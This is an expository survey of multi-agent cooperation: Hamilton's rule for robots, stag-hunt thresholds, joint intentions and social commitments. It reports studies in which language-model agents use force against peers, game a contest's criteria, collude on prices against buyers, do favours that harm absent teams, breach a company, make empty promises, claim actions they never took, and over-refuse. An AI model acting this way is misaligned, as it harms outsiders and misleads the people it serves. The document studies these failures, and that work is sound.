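A penalty makes an agent less likely to harm others. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask when an agent should accept a cost to help them. They adapt a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton formulated for altruism between relatives:

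$$r_{ij}B_j(u_i)\ge C_i(u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is what agent $i$ does, $C_i$ is its cost to $i$, $B_j$ is its benefit to $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is how closely $i$ and $j$ are related. In Butler and Egerstedt's example, a lioness feeds her sister's cub, which would otherwise starve. The benefit is 1 offspring, and the cost is 0.25 offspring because her own healthy cub gets less food. They put the relatedness at 0.5, and since 0.5 × 1 is more than 0.25, feeding the cub satisfies the rule.

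For robots, costs and benefits are measured by progress on tasks, such as how fast a robot approaches its destination. Relative importance, $r_{ij}=w_j/w_i$, replaces relatedness, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the importance of the two agents' tasks. Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can be greater than 1, so a robot may accept a large cost for a small benefit to a more important task.

Two simulated robots that have to swap places illustrate the rule. If each heads straight for its destination, they block each other and get stuck. Under the rule, they move around each other. When the blue robot's task is less important than the red one's, blue first backs away from its destination, then makes the larger detour.

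If an action affects several others, the agent adds up the weighted effects on all of them. Suppose that if A takes the long route, A and B each lose 1 and C gains 3. If all three tasks are equally important, the net benefit to the others is 3 − 1 = 2, which exceeds A's loss of 1, so A should take the long route. If C's task is only half as important, the net benefit is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is less than A's loss, so the rule doesn't require A to take it.

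Multiplying the rule through by $w_i$ shows that an agent accepts a loss whenever doing so doesn't lower the weighted total for everyone affected. The rule therefore has the same weakness as maximising the total. If the long route is closed and all the tasks are equally important, it lets A and B block the charger.

Butler and Egerstedt also point out some technical limits. Costs and benefits have to be in the same units, and the units don't quite match in their own two-robot example. The formula for how robots react to each other also has to be differentiable, so it isn't obvious how to apply the method to a yes-or-no choice between two routes. A more basic difficulty for agents with different owners is that the method takes the importance of each task as given, and the owners of A and B each have an incentive to say that their own cabinet is urgent.

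### Agents with incompatible instructions

The rules described so far work best when someone has foreseen that the agents will meet. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described what happened when its models met without a rule for the situation. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to convert one software project, each into a different programming language. None initially knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for up to four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

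Conflict broke out consistently. Agents with every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with one another's work. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution.
- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to carry on.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going when the run ended.

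With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to step in.

A high rate of truces doesn't rule out harm before the truce. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

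Agents can also agree to a truce on doubtful terms. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language made the program run best. One agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It won, and the others gave up what their users had asked for. The agents stopped fighting, but nobody had asked the losing users whether they accepted the contest.

No social law could have been useful for all three agents, because the project could end up in only one of the three languages. A law could still have set which agent goes first, as the robots' law does at junctions, and required the others to stop and ask their users. Anthropic's experiment doesn't test such a rule or show whether telling the agents about each other at the start would have been enough.

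Agents can also get in each other's way when their goals are compatible. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. When they had no other way to coordinate, they asked for turns so often that they flooded the system. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A simple rule limiting how often each agent could ask would have helped all of them.

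Copies of a model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both do it, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment. This is a problem for laws that are stable only against one agent at a time, because if breaking the law looks attractive to one copy, it probably looks attractive to all of them. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

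### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

An agreement among agents doesn't protect people outside it. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Sellers in such a market can normally win customers by undercutting each other, which keeps prices low.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. With every direct channel removed, they still colluded by watching the public list of prices and matching each other to the penny.

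The sellers do well by the earlier standards of cooperation, since their actions interlock to serve a common purpose and nobody coerces anyone. The harm falls on the buyers, if the baseline is the price under competition. For example, if competition would have brought a price down to 11 and the sellers hold it at 14, each purchase costs the buyer 3 more. Anthropic doesn't report how much the buyers lost, so the experiment shows how readily the agents colluded but not how serious the harm was.

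Banning private messages is not enough to prevent collusion in this market. The market's operator can't remove the public price list either, because buyers need it to compare prices. The operator would have to monitor the prices themselves, but matching prices don't prove collusion, since honest competition can also lead sellers to charge the same price.

Agents can harm outsiders even when they are only trying to help each other. Choudhury and colleagues tested language-model agents on trap tasks that always had a safe alternative, and found that 43.7% of the favours the agents completed harmed an absent team. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working together breached the AI company Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of the agents had tried to report or stop the attack.

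## Deciding whether to join a joint task

A rule against harm limits what A and B may do together but doesn't give either a reason to start. Each still has to decide whether to leave its parcels to help move a cabinet that neither can move alone.

In 1999, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process*, divided cooperation into four stages:

1. **Recognition:** an agent sees that cooperation could help with one of its goals.
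2. **Team formation:** the agent asks others for help.
3. **Plan formation:** the group negotiates a joint plan.
4. **Team action:** the members carry out the plan.

They found the same stages in existing systems such as the Contract Net. In practice, a group may have to go back a stage when something fails, but their model leaves this out for simplicity. The decision to join belongs to the first two stages.

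### Recognising that cooperation could help

In the model, an agent sees potential for cooperation on a goal when three things are true:

- It has the goal and believes that nobody has achieved it yet.
- It believes that some particular group can achieve the goal jointly.
- It can't achieve the goal alone, or it wants to avoid every action by which it could.

Robot A meets the last condition because the cabinet is too heavy for one robot. A stronger robot might meet it too if lifting the cabinet alone would damage its motor. Wooldridge and Jennings also mention agents that want help because a joint solution would be faster or more accurate. Their formal condition covers these agents only if they want to avoid working alone.

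The model defines the ability to achieve a goal strictly. A single agent is able if it knows of a specific action that is certain to work, or of one that is certain to show it what will work. Members of a group must mutually believe this about an action they would perform together. If B has never thought about the cabinet, A and B aren't "able" to move it under this definition, although two robots standing next to it obviously could. An agent seeking help must also know which group can provide it, so it can't simply broadcast a request as agents do in the Contract Net. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that this requirement may be too strong.

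### Forming a team

An agent can't guarantee that others will join, so the model treats forming a team as an attempt, with a result the agent hopes for and a minimum it intends to reach. A hopes the two robots will mutually believe that they can move the cabinet together and that each is committed to moving it for as long as A wants it moved. At the least, A intends them to mutually believe that A has this goal and thinks they can achieve it together. If B understands the request and declines, A has reached only the minimum.

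Even a successful attempt produces only a nominal commitment. B has agreed to help move the cabinet, but it may still object to the short route.

Wooldridge and Jennings assume that agents are honest about their goals. They also tie B's commitment to A's goal, so B loses its reason to help if A loses interest. That doesn't quite fit our robots, since B earns money from the cabinet too. Wooldridge and Jennings allow that one could drop this condition when partners have reasons of their own.

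A bigger gap is that the model doesn't explain why B should agree. Wooldridge and Jennings say that B's reasons depend on the domain. They avoid payoffs because putting a number on every possible outcome is impractical in many real problems. This is a fair objection to game theory, but whoever builds B still needs a rule for how B answers requests.

### Reasons to say yes

The simplest rule is benevolence, where B helps whenever it can. Wooldridge and Jennings refuse to assume that autonomous agents follow it. The rule can work well among robots with one owner, but if A and B have different owners, A's owner could keep B busy with A's parcels all day. Helping whoever asks can also hurt outsiders, as many of the favours in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment did.

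Another reason to join is dependence, which Sichman, Castelfranchi and colleagues studied in detail. A depends on B if A needs B's contribution to reach a goal. A can use this to work out whom to ask, but B has a reason to agree only if B needs something in return. If A only needed B to hold a door open, B would gain nothing by helping. In the cabinet example, A and B need each other for the same goal. Agents can also need each other for different goals, like two farmers who each want help with their own harvest.

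A third approach bases the decision on the agent's own motives. *Motivated Cooperation in Autonomous Agents* (Griffiths, 2000) describes agents with motivations that change in intensity over time. An agent works on whatever contributes most to its most pressing motivation, and it joins a task only if the goal, or the work itself, has value for its motivations. For example, someone who wants to empty a glass of beer may prefer drinking it to pouring it away. If B's battery is nearly flat, B may turn down the cabinet even though it pays more than parcels.

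The same flexibility makes B a risky partner. B may agree to help and soon lose interest, because a motivated agent leaves a task it no longer values, regardless of the effect on the others. Griffiths uses trust to represent how risky an agent believes each potential partner to be. Griffiths's approach is the most realistic of these for robots with different owners, because it considers whether A wants the cabinet moved separately from whether A can count on B.

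Finally, an agent may join for a share of the gain. The long route raises A's and B's combined earnings from 4 to 8, and both robots gain from an even split. How much trust they need depends on the size of each share.

### Working out the robots' decision

The robots' choice is what game theorists call a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Let $p$ be the probability, by A's estimate, that B will come and lift. If A starts on the cabinet by the short route, it earns 5 if B comes and 0 if B doesn't, so it expects $5p$. Parcels earn it 2 for certain. A should therefore join if

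$$5p>2,\quad\text{or}\quad p>0.4$$

By the long route, A expects $4p$ and needs $p$ to be above 0.5. If A and B take the short route and each pay C 1.5 in compensation, the threshold is higher still:

| Way of moving the cabinet | A's earnings if B comes | A's earnings if B doesn't | A should join if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, no payment | 5 | 0 | $p>0.4$ |
| Long route | 4 | 0 | $p>0.5$ |
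| Short route, with compensation | 3.5 | 0 | $p>0.57$ |

Avoiding harm therefore requires more trust. Suppose A puts $p$ at 0.45. It expects 2.25 from the short route and 1.8 from the long one, so it will join only if it is allowed to block C's charger. If the designer forbids this, A goes back to its parcels. C is safe, but the three robots earn 8 in total instead of the 12 they could have earned by the long route.

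The real difference may be larger because B has the same thresholds. B is less likely to come when it has to take the long route, so A's estimate of $p$ should also be lower for that route. If B has stayed away in the past, it may only have doubted that A would come.

An uneven split makes this worse. Suppose A demands 5.5 of the 8 that the long route brings in, leaving B 2.5. If both join, B still earns more than the 2 it gets from parcels, but it should join only if it is more than 80% sure that A will too. A's larger share therefore gives A a reason to doubt that B will join. With an even split, each agent should join if it is more than 50% sure that the other will.

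These thresholds assume that A cares only about its average earnings. A cautious agent of the kind in Tennenholtz's theory judges each option by its worst result. It would never join without a guarantee, because the worst result of joining is 0, which is less than the 2 it can be sure of by not joining.

### What a commitment adds

B can raise $p$ by committing itself to come. Before it does, A may be uncertain about:

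- **B's motives:** whether B wants to move the cabinet and will still want to at ten.
- **B's plan:** which route it will take and which end it will lift.
- **Their shared understanding:** whether B knows that A is coming, and knows that A knows the plan.

If both agents agree to "the long route, at ten, you take the front", they reduce all three kinds of uncertainty. If B keeps 90% of such commitments, A expects 3.6 from the long route, well above 2.

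But the commitment helps only if A has reason to believe it. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but whoever helps first has to trust the other to return the favour once the first harvest is in. They don't trust each other, so neither helps and both lose part of their crop.

A and B are in a better position than the farmers. B earns 2 from its parcels whatever A does, so it would gain nothing by tricking A into coming if it planned to stay away. If A's absence left more parcels for B, however, B would profit from a false promise. Even an honest promise can fail if B later gets a better offer. Gilbert holds that B would still be obliged to come, but A needs some reason to think that B meets its obligations, such as a penalty for leaving.

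People often cooperate without any explicit commitment. They rely on routines, watch what others are doing, feel loyal to their group, or want to avoid guilt. These habits and motives make some commitments unnecessary, but they also help to explain why commitments work. People who make a promise in front of others expect to feel guilty or lose the others' good opinion if they break it, and their partners can count on this. Robots have no such feelings, so the designer has to provide a substitute, such as a public record of broken promises or a system that enforces promises.

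### Learning to make commitments

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested agents in an environment that enforces their commitments. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other agents' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all the agents commit, the environment makes them carry out the plan; otherwise, they all choose their actions freely.

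This arrangement would remove the risk from the robots' stag hunt, so A would no longer need to estimate $p$. If B declined, A would know before leaving its parcels and would still earn 2. If both committed, B would have to come.

Zhu and colleagues used harder problems than a stag hunt. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. A promise without enforcement changes nothing, because each agent still does better by defecting. Each agent was trained to maximize only its own return, but the training took into account how its proposals affected whether the other would commit. The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Whenever they had no joint commitment, they defected. Agents that trained independently, without commitments, also learned to defect.

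The agents also learned to accept plans in which they would defect while the other cooperated, and to reject plans with the roles reversed. This protects them from a partner that always proposes to defect, because they reject its plans and defect too.

In another game, one agent could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no plan for a single move was good for both. When the agents could commit to a plan of several moves, they learned to take turns.

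Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents in a public goods game. The agents contribute to a pool that grows by half, but each does best by contributing nothing. Here the training penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if they all acted independently. The agents agreed to more than 99% of the joint proposals.

The totals suggest that some agents still did not contribute. In the usual version of this game, each agent can put in 1 and all agents share the pool equally. Five contributors would then gain 2.5 in total, while four contributors and one free-rider would gain 2. The reported total for five agents was 1.989. If there was one free-rider, it gained 1.2 and each contributor gained only 0.2, so the agreement was very unfair even though it left nobody worse off.

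The main limit for A and B is enforcement, because robots with different owners would need an outside system that both owners accept and that can make a robot lift. Training was also slow, taking 4 hours with two agents and 32 hours with ten, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses data inefficiently. The penalty for bad proposals protects only the agents in the game. A and B both earn more by taking the short route than from parcels, so their plan to take it would pass, even though C loses 3.

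### Spreading cooperation from a few agents

Enforcement makes partners reliable, but an agent might also persuade others to cooperate. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) placed specially trained "seed" agents among ordinary language-model agents to see whether cooperation would spread.

The researchers used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of each team speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more, which makes betrayal more tempting. To make the seeds, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments that a larger model, Kimi-K2, produced in simulated games.

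In scenarios that the seeds hadn't seen in training, teams without a seed cooperated 24.8% of the time. One seed with four ordinary teammates raised this to 62.2%, and all-seed teams reached 95.6%. Training agents on general reasoning instead of cooperative arguments had little effect, and teams of five agents trained this way cooperated only 31% of the time.

The effect varies a lot around this average. In a separate set of five runs per condition, one seed in a team of five raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a scenario about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war. In teams of ten, cooperation reached at least 98% with one seed in both scenarios.

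Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to persuasion. When a single seed stated its vote but gave no arguments, cooperation was only 38%. With three or four such seeds it was 50%, which is puzzling because three seeds are a majority in a team of five. Either the seeds didn't always vote as they recommended, or the figure also includes the opposing team. The test is therefore weaker evidence for persuasion than it first appears.

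Some of the effect lasted after the researchers replaced the seeds in teams that had become highly cooperative. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had started with one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that had started with three. The remaining agents could still see the result of the previous round, so they may have been following a successful pattern without adopting the seeds' reasons.

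The seeds had less influence when agents met in pairs. In Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents trade sugar and spice to survive, a population of trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for an untrained population. Because the researchers had trained every agent in the first population, this result shows that the training carries over to a new setting, but not that cooperation spreads. When they mixed trained and ordinary agents, the ordinary ones completed about 35% of trades with each other without seeds and 38% when half the population were seeds. Late in the simulation, the difference was larger, with 18% completed without seeds and 55% when half the population were seeds.

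Persuasion can also spread defection. One seed trained to argue for defecting cut cooperation among agents based on another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 62% to 13%.

For A and B, a seed could help if both are reliable but doubt each other, because a good argument may get both above the threshold. The seed is more dangerous if B is unreliable. Hsing and colleagues kept only training examples that argued for cooperation regardless of what the opponent did. A robot that reasoned this way would start on the cabinet even if B had only a 10% chance of coming, and by the long route it would expect to earn 0.4 instead of 2.

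A seed might not protect C either. Hsing and colleagues warn that spreading cooperation does harm if the norm that spreads is harmful. A robot that is good at persuading B to help could also persuade B to take the short route.

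## Making the commitment

Suppose robot A asks robot B to help carry the cabinet at ten, and B says "Sure". The designer has to decide what this answer commits the robots to. If it only gives each robot the goal of moving the cabinet, either one can leave without telling the other as soon as it finds a reason to stop. Levesque and colleagues looked for a commitment that would bind the two agents to each other, and they built it from the commitment a single agent can have.

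### One agent's persistent goal

In the formulas below, $\mathrm{BEL}_x\,p$ means that agent $x$ believes $p$, and $\mathrm{GOAL}_x\,p$ means that $x$ wants $p$. $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true at some point from now on, and $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true. $\mathrm{UNTIL}(s,r)$ means that $r$ stays true until $s$ becomes true.

An agent $x$ has $p$ as a persistent goal, for a reason $q$, if three conditions hold:

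1. $\mathrm{BEL}_x\,\neg p$. The agent believes that $p$ isn't true yet.
2. $\mathrm{GOAL}_x\,\Diamond p$. It wants $p$ to become true.
3. $\mathrm{UNTIL}(\mathrm{BEL}_x\,p\,\vee\,\mathrm{BEL}_x\,\Box\neg p\,\vee\,\mathrm{BEL}_x\,\neg q,\;\mathrm{GOAL}_x\,\Diamond p)$. It goes on wanting this until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that the reason $q$ has gone.

For A, $p$ could be "the cabinet is in the new office" and $q$ could be "A's owner wants it there". Levesque and colleagues call such an agent fanatically committed, because an offer of better-paid work isn't one of its grounds for stopping. They suggest that a better definition would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

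*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) keeps the core of this idea and gives agents a score called the intention quotient. An agent counts as committed to a goal if its score stays high from some point on and falls sharply only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't reach it.

### Why two persistent goals are not enough

Suppose A and B each have a persistent goal of moving the cabinet, and both know this. If A finds that the cabinet won't fit through the last door, the third condition ends A's goal. A may then simply leave, like a driver in the convoy who privately learns that the trip is pointless.

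An obvious repair is to treat the two robots as if they were one agent. We replace belief with mutual belief, written $\mathrm{MB}$, and replace the agent's goal with a mutual goal:

$$\mathrm{MG}(x,y,p)=\mathrm{MB}(\mathrm{GOAL}_x\,\Diamond p\,\wedge\,\mathrm{GOAL}_y\,\Diamond p)$$

In words, $x$ and $y$ mutually believe that they both want $p$. They would then keep this mutual goal until they mutually believed that the task was finished, hopeless or no longer worth doing.

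Levesque and colleagues show that this doesn't work, an observation they credit to Henry Kautz. When A alone learns that the task is hopeless, A has to drop the goal, so the mutual goal is gone. But the mutual goal was supposed to last until the robots mutually believed that the task was hopeless, and B still knows nothing about the door. The third condition has therefore failed, so A and B never had the commitment. Only agents that never discover anything privately could have a commitment of this kind.

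If we instead released both robots as soon as the mutual goal broke down, any doubt about a partner would end the agreement. B would be free to abandon the task if it lost sight of A behind the cabinet and began to wonder what A was doing.

### The weak goal and the joint persistent goal

The solution is to ask for less than a goal once the work has begun. An agent $x$ has a weak goal $p$ with respect to its partner $y$, written $\mathrm{WG}(x,y,p)$, if it is in one of these states:

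- $\neg\mathrm{BEL}_x\,p\,\wedge\,\mathrm{GOAL}_x\,\Diamond p$. It doesn't believe that the task is finished, and it wants to finish it.
- $\mathrm{BEL}_x\,p\,\wedge\,\mathrm{GOAL}_x\,\Diamond\,\mathrm{MB}\,p$. It believes that the task is finished, and it wants the partners to mutually believe this.
- $\mathrm{BEL}_x\,\Box\neg p\,\wedge\,\mathrm{GOAL}_x\,\Diamond\,\mathrm{MB}\,\Box\neg p$. It believes that the task is hopeless, and it wants the partners to mutually believe this.

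Two agents have a joint persistent goal $p$, for a reason $q$, if

1. $\mathrm{MB}\,\neg p$. They mutually believe that $p$ isn't true yet.
2. $\mathrm{MG}(x,y,p)$. They mutually believe that both want it.
3. $\mathrm{UNTIL}(\mathrm{MB}\,p\,\vee\,\mathrm{MB}\,\Box\neg p\,\vee\,\mathrm{MB}\,\neg q,\;\mathrm{MB}(\mathrm{WG}(x,y,p)\wedge\mathrm{WG}(y,x,p)))$. They go on mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that the task is finished, hopeless or no longer worth doing.

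So A and B both really want to move the cabinet when they start. After that, B has to allow that A may have found a problem and be on its way to report it.

A joint persistent goal also gives each partner a persistent goal of its own. Levesque and colleagues present this as an answer to Searle's question of where the individuals' intentions come from if a joint intention isn't just the sum of them.

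### How the duty to inform follows

Nobody has to add a rule that A must tell B about the door, because the definition already implies it:

1. A comes to believe that the cabinet will never get into the office, so A drops the goal of moving it. The joint persistent goal ends at this moment.
2. A and B don't yet mutually believe that the task is hopeless. By the third condition of the joint persistent goal they had until now, A must still have the weak goal.
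3. A no longer wants to move the cabinet and doesn't believe that it has arrived. The only remaining way to have the weak goal is to want both robots to mutually believe that the task is hopeless.
4. This stays true until they do mutually believe it, as long as A doesn't change its mind about the door. A therefore has a new persistent goal, which is to let B know.

By the same reasoning, an agent that privately discovers the task has succeeded has a duty to report it. Levesque and colleagues use this to explain why contracts usually specify something to deliver. A contractor has to show the client that the work is finished, so it would be strange to pay someone just to think about something.

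The definition does not cover the case where A learns that the reason for the task no longer holds, for example because the owner no longer wants the cabinet moved. None of the three states fits an agent that has dropped the goal in this case, so A would have to keep wanting to move the cabinet until B learned this too. Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996) reviewed a later version of the theory that adds a fourth state for this case, in which the agent believes that the reason no longer holds and wants both partners to mutually believe it.

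A stranger consequence is that A must keep working even if it suspects that B is about to call the task off. Levesque and colleagues argue that A won't waste effort for ever, because B is committed to telling A if the work is futile, and that the team would break up if partners quit at the first suspicion. This is reasonable when a message takes a second and the work takes little effort, but less so when messages are slow. Whether informing a partner is worth the effort is a separate question.

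### Joint intention

A joint persistent goal concerns a result. For a joint intention, the partners also have to do the work together knowingly:

$$\mathrm{JI}(x,y,a,q)=\mathrm{JPG}\bigl(x,y,\;\mathrm{DONE}_{xy}\,[\mathrm{UNTIL}(\mathrm{DONE}_{xy}\,a,\;\mathrm{MB}\,\mathrm{DOING}_{xy}\,a)]?;a,\;q\bigr)$$

The question mark and semicolon mean that the condition in square brackets is true when action $a$ begins. In words, $x$ and $y$ have a joint persistent goal of having done $a$ together while mutually believing, from start to finish, that they were doing it.

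This predicts much of what people say when they work together. Someone says "Ready" at the start, and an occasional "Uh-huh" maintains the mutual belief. It also predicts that each partner will care about the other's part. If A has lifted its end and sees B struggling, A will put its end down and try again.

However, each robot is committed to its own part only if the other does its part too, because lifting one end of a piano is useless if nobody lifts the other. If B's motor fails, A may refuse to lift even though A still could.

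### Creating the commitment by request and acceptance

The definition describes a state that two agents can be in, and they still need a way to get into it. Smith and Cohen define the messages that do this. They use a more durable version of the weak goal, in which an agent that discovers success or failure keeps trying to inform its partner until it succeeds. For the cabinet, the exchange goes like this:

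1. **Request.** A asks B to lift the front end at ten. A hopes that B will lift it and be committed to doing so because A wants it. At the least, A intends B to believe that they mutually believe in A's own commitment.
2. **Acceptance.** B tells A that it has taken on the commitment, for as long as A's own lasts.
3. **Result.** Once both know that both messages have been through, they have a joint persistent goal that B lifts the front end.

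A commits itself first, just by asking B. If A then finds that somebody else has moved the cabinet, it must tell B, even if B has not yet answered. This burden is small because A can expect B to accept or refuse soon. Having one side go first also avoids the deadlock that Velleman's conditional intentions allow.

B can refuse for any reason, and a refusal frees A from what it took on by asking. B can also make a counteroffer, which Smith and Cohen define as a refusal combined with a statement that B would accept a different request. For example, B could turn down the short route but say that it would come if A asked for the long one.

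The robots also have to close the exchange. When B reports that it has lifted its end of the cabinet, they don't yet mutually believe this, so A has to answer that it agrees. The theorem is about an action by one agent, so A and B would need a second request and acceptance to cover A's end.

The proof assumes that agents are sincere and that messages arrive. A more awkward limitation is that the model cannot treat a broken promise as a violation of the commitment. If B accepts and later just changes its mind, Smith and Cohen admit, their model only implies that A and B never had a joint persistent goal, which gives A's owner little basis for a complaint.

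Newer logics can express the complaint. In an example from *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026), three people jointly commit to going to a party, and one of them then fails to answer in the group chat. The logic represents her silence as a violation, while the other two remain committed to each other.

### When messages may get lost

All these definitions rely on mutual belief. Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always reach it. Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, objects that partners can't reach it in most realistic settings, because communication channels fail or messages may take any length of time to arrive.

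The best-known version of the difficulty is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analysed. Two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The generals never reach common knowledge of the plan, however many messages get through.

Suppose A and B had a rule under which they sometimes lift after exchanging messages, and neither ever lifts alone. Consider the case in which they lift after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender will lift either way. Since neither robot ever lifts alone, the receiver must lift even if that message gets lost. But then they lift after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The only rules left are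 to lift without any messages or never to lift.

A and B can cooperate without the certainty that this result rules out. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. A proposes the long route. If B receives the proposal, it replies and comes, and A comes if it receives the reply. Once B has replied, it can be 99% sure that A will come, so it expects to earn 3.96 from the cabinet, compared with 2 from its parcels. If B sends the reply three times and losses are independent, the chance that A receives none of them falls to one in a million.

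In practice, Singh says, agents can establish mutual beliefs only by stipulating conventions. For example, the designers of A and B could agree that a plan counts as settled once a reply has arrived. Without such a rule, a robot that took the definition literally would keep acknowledging acknowledgements for ever.

Another device is an expiry date, which Levesque and colleagues mention can be part of the reason $q$. The commitment then ends when the date passes, whatever has happened to the task. If A and B agree at the start that the commitment ends at noon, and both have reliable clocks, neither needs a message to know that it is over. This also works if A's radio breaks and A can't report the problem with the door.

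### Social commitments

Even when messages are reliable, A can't observe what B believes or wants. Singh objects to theories like that of Levesque and colleagues partly because they explain social facts through the members' mental states. In his example, a team that builds houses intends to put on the roof after the walls, although the crew that builds the walls then leaves for another job and doesn't care about the roof. He regards the duty to inform partners as a convention that makes sense only for some groups.

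He is right about large organisations, whose members often don't know one another. But the convoy example still shows what two partners risk without the duty. They can adopt the duty as a convention whenever one partner's private discovery would leave the other wasting effort.

A later paper by Singh objects on more practical grounds that the meaning of agents' messages shouldn't depend on their beliefs and intentions, because nobody can determine these in a uniform way when agents have different owners and designs. *Agent Communication Languages* adds that communication is inherently public, so if B says "Sure" without meaning it, A should still be able to hold B to it.

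A social commitment does this because it is a relation between agents that others can check. In the notation of Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, it has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and an outcome that the debtor owes once the condition is true. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, also include a time window and a way of being released:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
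| Debtor: who owes the action | B |
| Creditor: to whom | A |
| Condition | A is at the cabinet at ten |
| Action | B lifts the front end |
| Time window | By five past ten |
| Release | A tells B that it no longer needs help |

We can track such a commitment without knowing anything about the agents' minds. Singh gives the example of a buyer who commits to pay a seller if the goods arrive. When they arrive, the commitment becomes unconditional. The buyer satisfies it by paying and violates it by never paying. If the goods never arrive and the buyer never pays, the commitment expires. Likewise, B hasn't violated its commitment if A never turns up.

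The creditor can be an agent outside the partnership. A and B could owe it to C to keep the charger free at ten, whereas a joint persistent goal creates duties only between the agents who have it.

Social commitments are weaker in other ways. B could lift the front end at three minutes past ten, put it down again and claim to have done its part. It also wouldn't have to warn A about the door unless the robots had made a separate commitment to do so. The list of parts doesn't help B's designer decide how B should plan, either. The joint persistent goal is better for that. Smith and Cohen offer their formulas as a specification of how a team should behave, and the agents themselves needn't manipulate the formulas. But A's owner can't inspect B's program, and so needs a commitment that can be checked from a record of messages and actions.

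Unlike Gilbert's joint commitment, a social commitment from B to A binds only B, and A alone can release B from it.

### Promises that an agent can't keep

A promise is worthless if the agent has no means of keeping it. Language-model agents can easily make such promises, because the model writes the promise but other software determines whether the model runs again. A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may do nothing until the user writes again.

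Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. Their test is whether the agent's tools and the software that runs it offer any way to carry out the action when the condition holds and within the time window. A promise can fail the test because

- the agent lacks the ability, as when it promises an email and has no email tool,
- the agent won't be running at the right time and can't schedule anything, or
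- somebody else would have to act and the agent can't delegate, as in "A colleague will call you back".

Two related failures can also show up in a single reply. An agent with a reminder tool may promise a reminder without calling the tool, or it may say it has set a reminder when it hasn't.

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, including reminders, callbacks and requests to remember something for next time. They gave them to four small models that anyone can download, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each, in five setups. These are the failure rates when the models had a generic assistant's instructions and no description of when they would run:

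| Setup | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass cases to human staff | 23.7% |

In the setup without tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 59.7% across the four models. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its replies and usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

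The exact figures are uncertain, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. The automatic checker also called replies empty too often compared with human annotators. If we count every such disagreement in the models' favour, the small models still fail in at least 31.5% of cases. The failure rate also depends on the choice of requests. About half came from templates, and across both personas the models failed on 51.7% of those without tools but on only 26.2% of requests taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands.

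Tang and colleagues tried three remedies, and counted how often each made a model turn down a request that it could have served. They call this over-refusal. The table gives changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to call the right tool or say that it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
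| Check each reply and have the model rewrite those that fail | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

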